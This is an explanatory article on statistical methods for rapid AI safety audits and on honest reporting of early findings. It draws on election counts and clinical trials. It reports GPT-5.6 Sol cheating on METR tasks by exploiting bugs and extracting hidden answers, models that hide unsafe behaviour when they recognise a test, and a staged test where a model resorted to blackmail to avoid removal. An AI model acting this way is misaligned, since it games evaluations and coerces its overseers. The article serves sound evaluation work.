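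But the corrected estimate isn't necessarily precise. With the grader in this example, its standard error is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the human grades alone. The machine's false alarms are so common that correcting for them adds more noise than the extra 1,800 grades remove.

A later version of the method gives the machine grades a weight *λ* between 0 and 1:

estimate = human rate on the sample + *λ* × (machine's rate on all responses − machine's rate on the sample)

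Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *λ* = 0 uses only the human grades. The best weight is the covariance between human and machine grades divided by the variance of the machine grades, or about 0.27 here. This weight reduces the standard error from 0.94 points with human grades alone to 0.83, about as much as a quarter more human grading would.

A better grader would help much more. If its specificity were 99.5% instead of 95%, the best weight would be 0.78 and the standard error would fall to 0.51 points. Reaching that standard error with human grades alone would take more than 500 grades instead of 200.

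If people checked only the flagged responses in the full set, they would remove the 98 false alarms, which are most of the machine's mistakes, but miss the four unsafe responses that the machine passed. The estimate would be 1.8%, which is too low, and nothing in the checked responses would show this.

### Three scoring rules, three results

Even if every response is graded perfectly, the result depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. METR's June 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme example.

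METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. Some of its submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

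Buntz gives the results under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement, but still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work.

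These differences are so large partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Estimates far above 16 hours depend on extending a curve past nearly all the data. Suppose a model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by 0.6. Its time horizon would be about 14 hours. If counting cheating as success raised the 60% to 80%, its time horizon would rise to about 52 hours.

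More runs would narrow the interval around each estimate, but they would not settle how to score attempts in which the model cheats. METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This rule measures how well the model does the work as set, but it may underestimate the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success overestimates the model's ability if finding a hidden answer is easier than solving the task. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes data from some of the most informative tasks and can bias the estimate, just as leaving out unfinished runs can.

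The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the audit is meant to measure. Someone who wants to know whether a model can be trusted to work unsupervised should count cheating as a failure, and might also report how often it happens as a separate result. The auditor should choose the rule before she sees which one gives the result she prefers.

METR believes that the instructions in its agent software also affect how often a model cheats, so another auditor could get a different result with the same model, tasks and scoring rule. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

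### When the full evaluation is wrong

A rapid sample can match the full evaluation exactly and still be wrong, because the full evaluation may itself be wrong. One cause is contamination, when test questions appear in a model's training data. The model may then answer from memory, which inflates its score on a random tenth of the questions about as much as on the whole set.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on both the public training set and the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The first version of the model's *System Card* (2025) said that Anthropic had used only the training set. Anthropic later corrected this and replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not used in training. Running each public test question a hundred times would not have revealed that the model had been trained on them, because the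 results would not have looked unusual.

Mistakes can also occur after the tests are complete. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave incorrect results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic published the right numbers in August 2025 in a document about a newer model, and later corrected the original system card.

A small sample can be more accurate than a full evaluation if the auditor uses the time saved to grade it carefully. If 2% of the responses to 2,000 prompts are failures, an automated grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses would overestimate the failure rate by 4.7 percentage points. If experts instead graded the responses to 100 random prompts without mistakes, the standard error of their estimate would be only 1.4 points.

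## What goes wrong when results are read before testing is finished?

Early results can mislead because the tests that finish first may be easier or harder than the rest, and because someone who watches the results arrive may stop when chance has made them look good. A large early sample does not prevent either problem. At midnight on election night in 2020, Donald Trump led Pennsylvania by about half a million votes, but he lost the state.

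### Votes counted early and votes counted late

The table follows Pennsylvania's count, using figures from WITF's *Who led the blue shift* (2020), TribLive and WITF's *Why AP called Pennsylvania for Democrat Joe Biden* (2020).

| Time | Leader | Lead in votes |
|---|---|---|
| November 3, midnight | Trump | about 500,000 |
| November 4 | Trump | 196,000 |
| November 5, 7 a.m. | Trump | about 164,000 |
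| November 6, afternoon | Biden | over 13,000 |
| November 7, late morning | Biden | 34,243 |

Trump's midnight lead came mostly from in-person votes. Counties also had more than 2.6 million mail ballots to count, which took longer and favoured Biden.

Biden's lead of 34,243 votes was 0.51 percentage points, so officials had counted about 6.7 million votes by then. Half a million votes is more than 7% of that total, so Trump's midnight lead was at least 7 points. If officials had instead counted a random 3 million ballots by midnight, the margin of error on the lead would have been about 0.1 points.

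The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here's what the 'blue shift' in Pennsylvania looks like* (2020) notes that people expected Trump's early lead to narrow as officials counted the mail ballots. The Associated Press could call the state with roughly 62,000 mail ballots left because it had worked out that Trump would not catch up when they were counted. Judging an incomplete count requires knowing what kind of votes are missing as well as how many.

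*One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift* (Curiel, Stewart and Williams, 2021) reports that margins in recent presidential elections have tended to move towards the Democrat as counting goes on. But the direction depends on when the comparison starts. In 2020, the final national result was more Republican than the first three hours of reports, according to a Claremont McKenna College summary of a report by John Fortier and Charles Stewart. Some states probably reported their mail ballots first.

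### Mexico's quick counts

Mexico's electoral institute, INE, publishes an election-night estimate based on results from polling stations it selects at random beforehand. For the 2024 presidential election, its committee of statisticians drew 7,602 of the country's 170,174 polling stations, taking a separate random sample in each of 300 electoral districts. INE's *Informe Final de Actividades* (2024) reports that 5,651 of the sampled stations, about 3% of all stations in the country, had sent results by 22:50, when the committee made its estimate.

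| Candidate | Quick-count interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claudia Sheinbaum | 58.3% to 60.7% | 59.76% |
| Xóchitl Gálvez | 26.6% to 28.6% | 27.45% |
| Jorge Álvarez Máynez | 9.9% to 10.8% | 10.32% |

The midpoint of each interval was within 0.3 points of the final result, which is reported in INE's *Resultados Cómputos 2024* (2025) and based on 60.1 million votes. The institute ran 12 quick counts that night and gives final results for 11 of them. All 44 vote-share intervals in those 11 counts contained the final figure.

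The published intervals were wider than sampling error alone required. The committee had calculated that a full sample would give intervals at most 0.47 points wide, but the published ones were up to 2.4 points wide, partly because the committee merged the intervals of three teams working separately. The 44 results are also far from independent, because when one candidate gains, another loses.

At 22:50 a quarter of the presidential sample was missing, and the missing stations were not a random subset. *Dealing with missing data under stratified sampling designs* (Rodríguez, Nieto-Barajas and Pérez-Pérez, 2022) lists six earlier quick counts, which received between 67.5% and 95.1% of their samples in time. How soon a station reports depends on whether it is rural or urban, how many voters it has, and whether officials and party representatives disagree about the result. Rodríguez and his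 co-authors therefore argue that a larger sample would not solve the problem.

The committee sampled extra polling stations in two states whose clocks are an hour behind the capital's. By 22:50 it had results from all 300 districts. Estimating each district separately keeps districts that report slowly from being underweighted, but it doesn't correct for stations that report late within a district. In the election for governor of Yucatán, where only 59% of the sample had arrived, the midpoint of the winner's interval was 2.4 points too low. The committee warns that a very incomplete sample could give inaccurate estimates, and says the wide gap between the presidential candidates reduced this risk in 2024.

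### AI results that arrive out of order

An AI auditor can choose the order of her tests. If the file lists plain requests before attacks, as in the earlier example, she can shuffle it before starting so that the first 100 prompts are a random sample.

Shuffling controls when tests start but not when they finish. Suppose a developer starts 100 agent tasks at once. The agent succeeds on 80% of the 60 short tasks and 30% of the 40 long ones, so its full score will be (48 + 12)/100 = 60%. After an hour, all the short tasks and ten of the long ones have finished, and three of those ten succeeded. The interim score is (48 + 3)/70, or about 73%.

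The developer could avoid this by picking 30 tasks at random in advance and waiting for all 30 to finish before reading any results. Alternatively, she could weight the two groups by their size, as INE does with districts, which gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The weighting works only if the ten long tasks that have finished resemble the other 30, and they may not. An agent might quickly finish the long tasks it can solve and keep trying on the others, which would make the early score too high. Or it might give up first on the hardest ones, which would make the score too low.

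A similar problem affects tests with simulated conversations of different lengths, because the shortest ones usually finish first. If harmful replies become more common as a conversation goes on, the first results will make the model look safer than it is.

Interim scores often leave out runs that crashed. Suppose 54 of 100 runs succeed, 36 fail and 10 crash. Leaving out the crashes gives 54/90 = 60%, but the true score could be anywhere from 54% (if all ten would have failed) to 64% (if all ten would have succeeded). If the agent ran out of time under the test's own rules, the crash counts as a failure. If the testing software broke, the developer should run the task again.

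### How repeated looks create false alarms

Optional stopping means looking at results as they arrive and using them to decide when to stop testing. It causes errors even when the prompts are in random order.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's failure rate is above or below a limit of 10%, and the true rate is exactly 10%. If she runs 500 random prompts and tests the result once at the 5% significance level, she has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate differs from the limit. Testing after every 100 prompts and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to about 14%.

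| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five separate samples, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of at least one. The chance is lower for repeated looks at one growing sample because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

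Optional stopping also exaggerates results, even when the verdict is right. Suppose the true failure rate is 8%, below the 10% limit. If the auditor first checks the results after 100 prompts, she would find a rate significantly below the limit if she saw 4 failures or fewer. There is a 9% chance of this, and the reported rate in those cases would average 3.4%, less than half the true rate.

### Clinical trials that stop early

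Medical researchers have measured this exaggeration in trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to be working. In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 trials on the same questions that had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if a drug cut the risk of a heart attack by 20% in full-length trials, the cut in stopped trials would typically be 43%, since 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57. The difference was largest in trials with few events.

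The plan for that study, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, explains that stopping rules tend to end a trial when its results are at a random high. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises an earlier review by Montori and colleagues of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit. On average, the trials had recruited 63% of the planned patients, and half had recorded 66 or fewer outcome events. The median reduction in risk was 47%, and trials with fewer events reported larger effects.

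The comparison between stopped and unstopped trials probably overstates the bias somewhat. If several trials test equally good drugs, those with a lucky start stop early, so the ones that run to full length give estimates that are slightly too low on average. Trials may also stop early because the drug really is unusually effective under their conditions. But neither point makes the estimate from a stopped trial reliable on its own, especially when it rests on few events. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, warns of a high risk of overestimation when researchers make unplanned checks after very few events and have no statistical rule for stopping.

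### Testing snapshots until one passes

Developers can also repeat a test on successive snapshots of a model during training, and release one that passes. Suppose a snapshot passes if it fails on no more than 7 of 100 random prompts. A snapshot with a true failure rate of 12% has a 7.6% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests ten snapshots, each on new prompts, and training has not made any of them safer, the chance that at least one passes is

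1 − 0.924¹⁰ = 55%

If the developer uses the same 100 prompts each time and changes the training whenever a snapshot fails, the model may learn to handle those prompts, or very similar ones, without becoming safer elsewhere. A model that hides unsafe behaviour when it recognises a test could also pass, and repeating the test would not reveal either problem.

A safety test that guided a model's training is weaker evidence that the model is safe than a test that didn't. Training a model to do better on a safety test isn't wrong in itself, since the purpose is to make the model safer. A developer may also weigh many kinds of evidence instead of simply waiting for a set of tests to pass.

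The developer can keep a second set of prompts that nobody uses until she has chosen a snapshot. In the example, an unimproved snapshot that passed the first test by luck would have only a 7.6% chance of passing the second. But if it fails and she resumes training until a later snapshot passes, she has used the second set to choose a snapshot too, and she needs a third.

### Stopping boundaries

An auditor can look early without raising the overall chance of a false alarm if she demands stronger evidence at each look. The table shows an invented audit of 500 random prompts against the 10% limit. The last three columns give the highest failure rate at which she could stop under each rule and conclude that the model is below the limit.

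| Prompts run | Failures so far | Failure rate | Ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 2.8% | cannot stop |
| 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 26 | 8.7% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| 500 | 48 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

Under the ordinary test, she could stop after 100 prompts and report a failure rate of 4%. Under either of the other rules, she would continue and end with a rate of 9.6%, too close to the limit to reach a verdict.

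The Pocock rule is equally strict at every look. With five looks, the result must be 2.41 standard errors from the limit instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires 4.56 standard errors at the first look but only 2.04 at the last, so an auditor who completes all 500 prompts faces almost the same threshold as if she hadn't looked earlier. Both rules keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over all five looks, but she must set the number of looks in advance. They don't remove the exaggeration, because stopping at the first look still requires an extreme result.

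### Intervals that stay valid at every look

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so an auditor can stop whenever she likes.

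For a failure rate, one confidence sequence is easy to calculate. After *f* failures in *n* prompts, it keeps every rate *p* for which

chance of exactly *f* failures in *n* prompts at rate *p* > 0.05 / (*n* + 1)

To see why this works, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 coin and bets against the claim that the true rate is *p*. After *n* prompts, the gambler's holding is

1 / [ (*n* + 1) × chance of exactly *f* failures at rate *p* ]

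The gambler starts with 1 coin and cannot go into debt. If *p* is the true rate, the game is fair, so the expected holding after the next prompt always equals the current holding. The chance of ever reaching 20 coins is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would have more than 1 coin on average. The interval excludes *p* only once the holding reaches 20 coins, so the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

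For the audit in the table, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 0.4% to 14.5% after 100 prompts, which includes the limit. After 500 prompts, the interval is 5.6% to 15.0%. The Wilson interval at that point, which is valid only if she looks once, is 7.3% to 12.5%. The confidence sequence is almost twice as wide because it allows her to look at any time. If another model had failed on only 4 of the first 200 prompts, the upper end would be 7.9%, and she could stop with 300 prompts unused.

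*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about how models work internally, gives another formula. It divides the 5% among all possible looks by allowing an error probability of 6 × 0.05/(π²*n*²) at look *n*. These add up to 5% however long the test goes on. The margin is then

√( ln(2/*δ*ₙ) / 2*n* )

where *δ*ₙ is the error probability for that look. This gives ±26 points after 100 prompts and ±13 after 500. It is much wider than the gambler's interval when failures are uncommon, because it makes no use of the fact that low failure rates vary less.

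### Election audits that continue until the evidence is strong enough

Some election officials use the same idea in risk-limiting audits, which check a reported winner. They draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported result, continuing until the evidence is strong enough to stop or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will accept a wrong winner.

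Suppose the reported result is 55% to 45% and the risk limit is 5%. In one version of the audit, officials start with the number 1 and multiply it by 1.1 for each sampled ballot for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each one for the reported loser. They stop if the number reaches 20. If the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1, and if the reported winner really lost, it is lower. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, by the gambler's argument.

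If the reported shares are right, this takes about 600 ballots on average. For a result of 51% to 49%, it takes about 15,000. The closer the race, the larger the sample. An AI auditor could work the same way, starting with a small random sample and extending it towards the full set only when the result is near the limit.

### Savings in language-model tests

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied the Pocock method to recorded results of 206 models that answer questions about images. The benchmark combined six question sets totaling about 14,400 questions.

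| Desired margin of error | Share of the benchmark needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | about 15% |
| ±2.5 points | about 20% |
| ±2 points | about 30% |
| ±1.5 points | about half |

These savings come mainly from accepting a less precise score. An evaluator who knew in advance that 20% of the questions would give ±2.5 points could have chosen that sample size and checked the result once. Sequential testing is useful when an evaluator doesn't know how many questions she will need.

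The method helps more in comparisons, because nobody knows the gap between two models beforehand. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When the gap was more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the work. About 24% of pairs never showed a significant difference, and most of those were less than 1.2 points apart. Testing whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one took 63% of the questions on average.

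The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. That comparison favours the sequential method because it could use the whole benchmark when needed. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many pairs, so some of the differences they found may be false alarms.

*CELEUS* (2026) combines bets like the gambler's with predicted results for the items it hasn't yet run, much like the predictions used in the corrected random sample. It first estimates the result for the available set of items, then widens the interval to cover the broader population. This separates the full-set rate from the general rate, which an auditor who stops early could otherwise confuse.

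None of these methods corrects for testing items in a non-random order. If the earlier set of 2,000 prompts began with the plain requests, the first 200 would produce 4 failures on average. The auditor's confidence sequence would then let her stop and conclude that the failure rate was below 10%, when it is 12%.

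## How should an early safety finding be reported?

An early safety finding should state what the sample estimates, how uncertain the estimate is and what the auditor has not tested. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed the benchmarks, which came from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to select items, and 12.3% relied entirely on easily obtained datasets. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

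*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 audit reports on leading models, written by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and 2025. It scored how fully each report covered nine topics (0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their own limitations (1.30) and on what they evaluated (1.25), and lowest on the access and resources that the evaluators had (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access or resources, which include time, so a reader can't tell whether the testing was rushed or thorough.

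These scores measure disclosure rather than quality. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

### What to include

The table lists what a report on a rapid audit should state, and the mistake that each entry helps to prevent.

| What to state | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Taking a failure rate on hard prompts for the rate in real use |
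| List of items and how the auditor drew them | Treating hand-picked prompts as a random sample |
| Number of items and repeats | Taking 100 attempts at one task for 100 tasks |
| Model version, safeguards and settings | Applying the result to a product that nobody tested |
| Grader and its error rates | Counting false alarms as failures |
| Interval and the method behind it | Treating a chance difference as a real one |
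| Stopping rule | Trusting a result that the auditor stopped at a lucky moment |
| What the audit did not test | Assuming that an untested danger is absent |
| Date of the full result | Quoting the early estimate after a better one exists |

An interval is ambiguous unless the report states whether it estimates the full-set rate or the general rate, because the two need different calculations. The report should also define a failure. Anthropic asks researchers who design wellbeing tests to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to point out gaps in the evidence for that choice.

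The settings include the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares Terminal-Bench scores across setups with different computing resources. The gap in scores between the best- and worst-resourced setups was larger than the few percentage points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. If an auditor used a setup with fewer resources to save time, readers need to know before they compare her result with others.

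If people graded the responses, the report should say how many people graded each one and how they settled disagreements. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations based on five real sets of human ratings, covering subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons between models, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. But if the auditor of a rapid sample only wants to know what the majority would decide, the study's results support grading many items with a few raters each.

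A failure rate also needs a standard to compare it with. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises developers for publishing strong results on tests of dangerous capabilities without explaining why those results indicate safety. An auditor can avoid this by stating before testing what result would count as too dangerous. She should also report how easy failures are to notice. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) argues that accuracy measures how often a model is right but not whether anyone could catch its errors. For example, two models could each fail 2% of tasks, but one might return an error message while the other gives a confident wrong answer.

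Finally, the report should say when the finding stops being valid. Staufer and colleagues suggest naming the changes that would make an evaluation obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that findings expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The release of a new version is an obvious point for an early finding to expire.

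### What existing guidance asks for

Staufer and colleagues propose that auditors publish an "audit card" with each evaluation, either as a separate document or as part of a longer report. The card has six parts: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. In each part, the auditors should explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. The proposal refers to other literature for the technical details of particular kinds of test, so an auditor could complete the card thoroughly and still need statistical guidance on the interval.

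*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft voluntary guidance that NIST released in January 2026. One of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results. NIST notes that automated benchmarks may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and many rapid audits face the same constraints.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. NAAIMES is a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The document advises outside evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they run a test, to check automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample, and to record every change to the procedure and its effect on the results. That record is particularly useful in a rapid audit, where an auditor may adjust prompts during testing. But the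 document offers only partial guidance on reporting a quick safety test, because it excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also describes as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

Anthropic's November 2026 post covers safety tests directly. According to Ryan, its three priorities are to define the measure before testing, to validate AI graders against human judgment, and to report uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. It also recommends recording the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. The advice overlaps heavily with NIST's and NAAIMES's, which suggests that developers and governments broadly agree on the basics, although no developer has to follow the advice.

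Pollsters have stricter disclosure rules. The American Association for Public Opinion Research requires its members to disclose who paid for a poll, who conducted it, the exact questions, the population, how they recruited respondents, the dates, the sample size, the weighting and the precision of the results. A member who reports a margin of error for a sample that wasn't random must explain the statistical model behind it. The same rule would suit AI audits that use hand-picked prompts. The Wilson interval for 12 failures in 100 means little if the auditor chose the 100 prompts because they looked likely to cause failures.

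An AI auditor may have good reason not to publish all her prompts. Developers could train on them, deliberately or not, and some prompts might help people misuse the model. She could publish a few examples and show the full list to an independent reviewer. She could also publish a digital fingerprint of the list before testing, so that the reviewer could later confirm that she had not changed the list.

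Disclosure helps others find out why a result was wrong, but it doesn't make results accurate. Many pollsters follow disclosure rules, yet the typical error of polls is still about twice what their stated margins imply.

### Twelve failures in 100, reported twice

Suppose a news site reports the auditor's early result under the headline "AI model gives dangerous answers 12% of the time". Readers may take "of the time" to mean during ordinary use, where the rate in the earlier example was 2.25%. The headline also makes the figure look exact and final. "AI model passes 88% of safety tests" would mislead in the other direction, because the same model failed on about half of the deliberate attacks.

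Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that measurement supports. She gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in laboratory protocols. That result isn't direct evidence that the model can help someone rescue a failed experiment, though the two skills may overlap. The auditor measured how a grader marked 100 responses to prompts from one set. A sound statement might read:

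> In an early test of a pre-release model, an automated grader marked 12 of 100 responses as unsafe. The auditor drew the 100 prompts at random from a set of 2,000 and ran each one once. With the same grader, the failure rate on the full set will probably be between 7% and 20% (95% Wilson interval). A fifth of the prompts in the set are attacks designed to defeat the model's refusals. The model failed on 10 of the 20 attacks in the sample and 2 of the 80 plain requests, so the overall rate does not measure how often ordinary users will get unsafe responses. The product's filters were off, and the test did not cover long conversations. Experts have not yet checked the grader. The auditor chose the sample size in advance and will publish the full result on December 1, whatever it shows.

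The report should also give an interval for each group. Ten failures in 20 attacks gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%, and two failures in 80 plain requests gives 0.7% to 8.7%. The sample is large enough to show that attacks cause failures much more often than plain requests do, but too small to estimate the failure rate under attack precisely.

A headline can't include all these details, but "AI model fails 12 of 100 safety prompts in early test" is short and accurate. Writing "12 of 100" instead of "12%" tells readers how small the sample was. If an auditor finds no failures in 100 prompts, she should report the highest failure rate consistent with that result (about 3%) instead of calling the model safe.

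Coverage of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test shows the risk of reporting a finding without its test conditions. Transformer quotes the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and reports that the finding was mentioned in Congress. The headline describes a general habit, but the behaviour occurred in a staged scenario. After AISI criticised such tests, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said it was easy to steer a model towards a headline-grabbing result. Exaggerated reporting can therefore also make a genuine finding easier to dismiss.

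### Allowing for more than chance error

The interval of 7% to 20% allows only for which prompts the auditor happened to draw. If she wants to estimate a rate beyond the test set, she can widen it to allow for non-sampling error. The usual way is to combine two standard deviations:

total standard error = √( sampling error² + non-sampling error² )

This assumes that the two errors are independent. The table shows the 95% margin, in percentage points, around an estimate of 12% for three assumed typical sizes of non-sampling error. It uses the textbook interval for simplicity.

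| Typical non-sampling error | Margin with 100 prompts | Margin with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±6.4 | ±2.0 |
| 2 points | ±7.5 | ±4.4 |
| 4 points | ±10.1 | ±8.1 |

With a typical non-sampling error of 4 points, testing ten times as many prompts reduces the margin by only a fifth.

The best source for this figure is a record of past audits. Suppose an auditor compares ten earlier estimates with the failure rates developers later measured in real use, and finds a typical miss of 5 points. Sampling error alone would have produced a typical miss of 3 points. The non-sampling error is then about √(5² − 3²) = 4 points. The same calculation for the US Senate polls described earlier gives √(3.7² − 2.0²), or about 3.1 points.

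With only ten audits, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 points, even if the audits' errors were independent and followed a bell curve. Most auditors have even fewer audits to draw on, so they would have to choose a figure by judgment. One objection to widening the interval is that this makes it subjective. Two careful auditors could publish different intervals for the same data, and a developer could choose a figure large enough to make a bad result look inconclusive.

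The objection is a good reason to keep the ordinary interval, but not to ignore non-sampling error. An auditor who publishes only the ordinary interval as an estimate of the rate in use is assuming that the non-sampling error is zero, which is also a judgment and rarely a plausible one. She can instead publish both intervals, choosing the extra width before she sees the results and explaining where it comes from, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own figure.

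Widening the interval works best when the error could go either way. An auditor who knows the direction of the error should correct the estimate or extend the interval mainly on that side. Reasonable widening can't make a 12% rate on a set full of attacks a good estimate of a 2.25% rate in ordinary use, so the auditor should reweight those results. But the direction can be surprising. OpenAI, for example, found models that respected warnings more often in real use than in tests.

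### How readers respond to uncertainty

An auditor who reports uncertainty as a numerical range may lose only a little of her readers' trust. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure alone, such as an unemployment rate. Others saw the same figure with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. The range made people see the figure as more uncertain, but it reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly. The verbal statement reduced trust more.

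These results support writing "between 7% and 20%" rather than "this estimate is uncertain". The experiments mostly used familiar public statistics, so the effect could differ for AI safety, where readers may suspect an auditor of wanting to alarm or reassure them. The experiments also measured trust, and readers can trust an interval they misunderstand.

Readers are more likely to misunderstand a report that gives a probability. In experiments also published in 2020, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed people election forecasts as either expected vote shares or chances of winning. The chances of winning made people more certain of the outcome and confused many of them. Some mistook a candidate's chance of winning for a share of the vote. If a candidate is forecast to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of 2 points, the chance of winning is 84%,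 which would be a landslide if it were a vote share.

Starting from a uniform prior, an audit that finds 12 failures in 100 prompts implies a 98% chance that the model's failure rate on such prompts is below 20%. A reader could easily take "98%" to mean that 98% of the responses were safe, when only 88% of those sampled were. The auditor should first report the count and the range of failure rates. If a decision depends on the probability of crossing a limit, she can add that probability in a full sentence that also gives the limit.

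### When to act before the full result

Someone who acts on an early finding risks a false alarm, and someone who waits risks missing a danger. Let *q* be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the model is too dangerous to release as planned. Delaying the release is the better choice when

*q* × cost of a missed danger > (1 − *q*) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed danger would cost ten times as much as a false alarm, this means delaying whenever *q* is above 1/11, or 9%.

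Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 10%, and an early sample of 100 prompts finds 7 failures. With a uniform prior, the chance that the true rate is above 10% is about 20%. The model is probably within the limit, but a delay is still justified if missing a danger would do ten times as much harm as delaying unnecessarily. The auditor's original result, 12 failures, gives a chance of about 79%. Neither result is significantly different from 10% at the usual 5% level. An early decision to delay doesn't require statistical significance, because significance tests are designed to limit false alarms and don't account for the harm of missing a danger.

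The consequences of a false alarm and of a missed danger are hard to estimate, and people will disagree about them. A delay costs the developer money, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on others, so a developer may choose a higher threshold for acting than the public would. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore warnings. An auditor can reduce the harm from either error by recommending steps that are easy to reverse, such as keeping one feature off until the full result arrives. If the full result will arrive before anyone has to decide, she can wait for it.

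An auditor can report a confirmed severe failure without knowing how often it happens. If a model gives working instructions for a dangerous weapon once in 100 tests, the auditor should tell the developer that day. The auditor should first save the full record of the conversation, check which model version and settings produced it, and have an expert confirm that the response is as dangerous as it looks. Running the prompt again can help show how often the model fails, but a safe second response doesn't cancel the first failure.

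An auditor with an early safety finding should usually tell the developer first, and publish the details only when they will no longer help attackers. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. In an urgent case, the developer could have hours instead of weeks to respond. The report can say that the failure occurred, how the auditor found it and that its frequency is unknown.

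Developers have also acted on individual incidents. Ryan reports that after incidents in its own safety testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access. A developer can take such a step before estimating how often the problem would recur.

### How to word an inconclusive result

A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices carry out a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the whole series.

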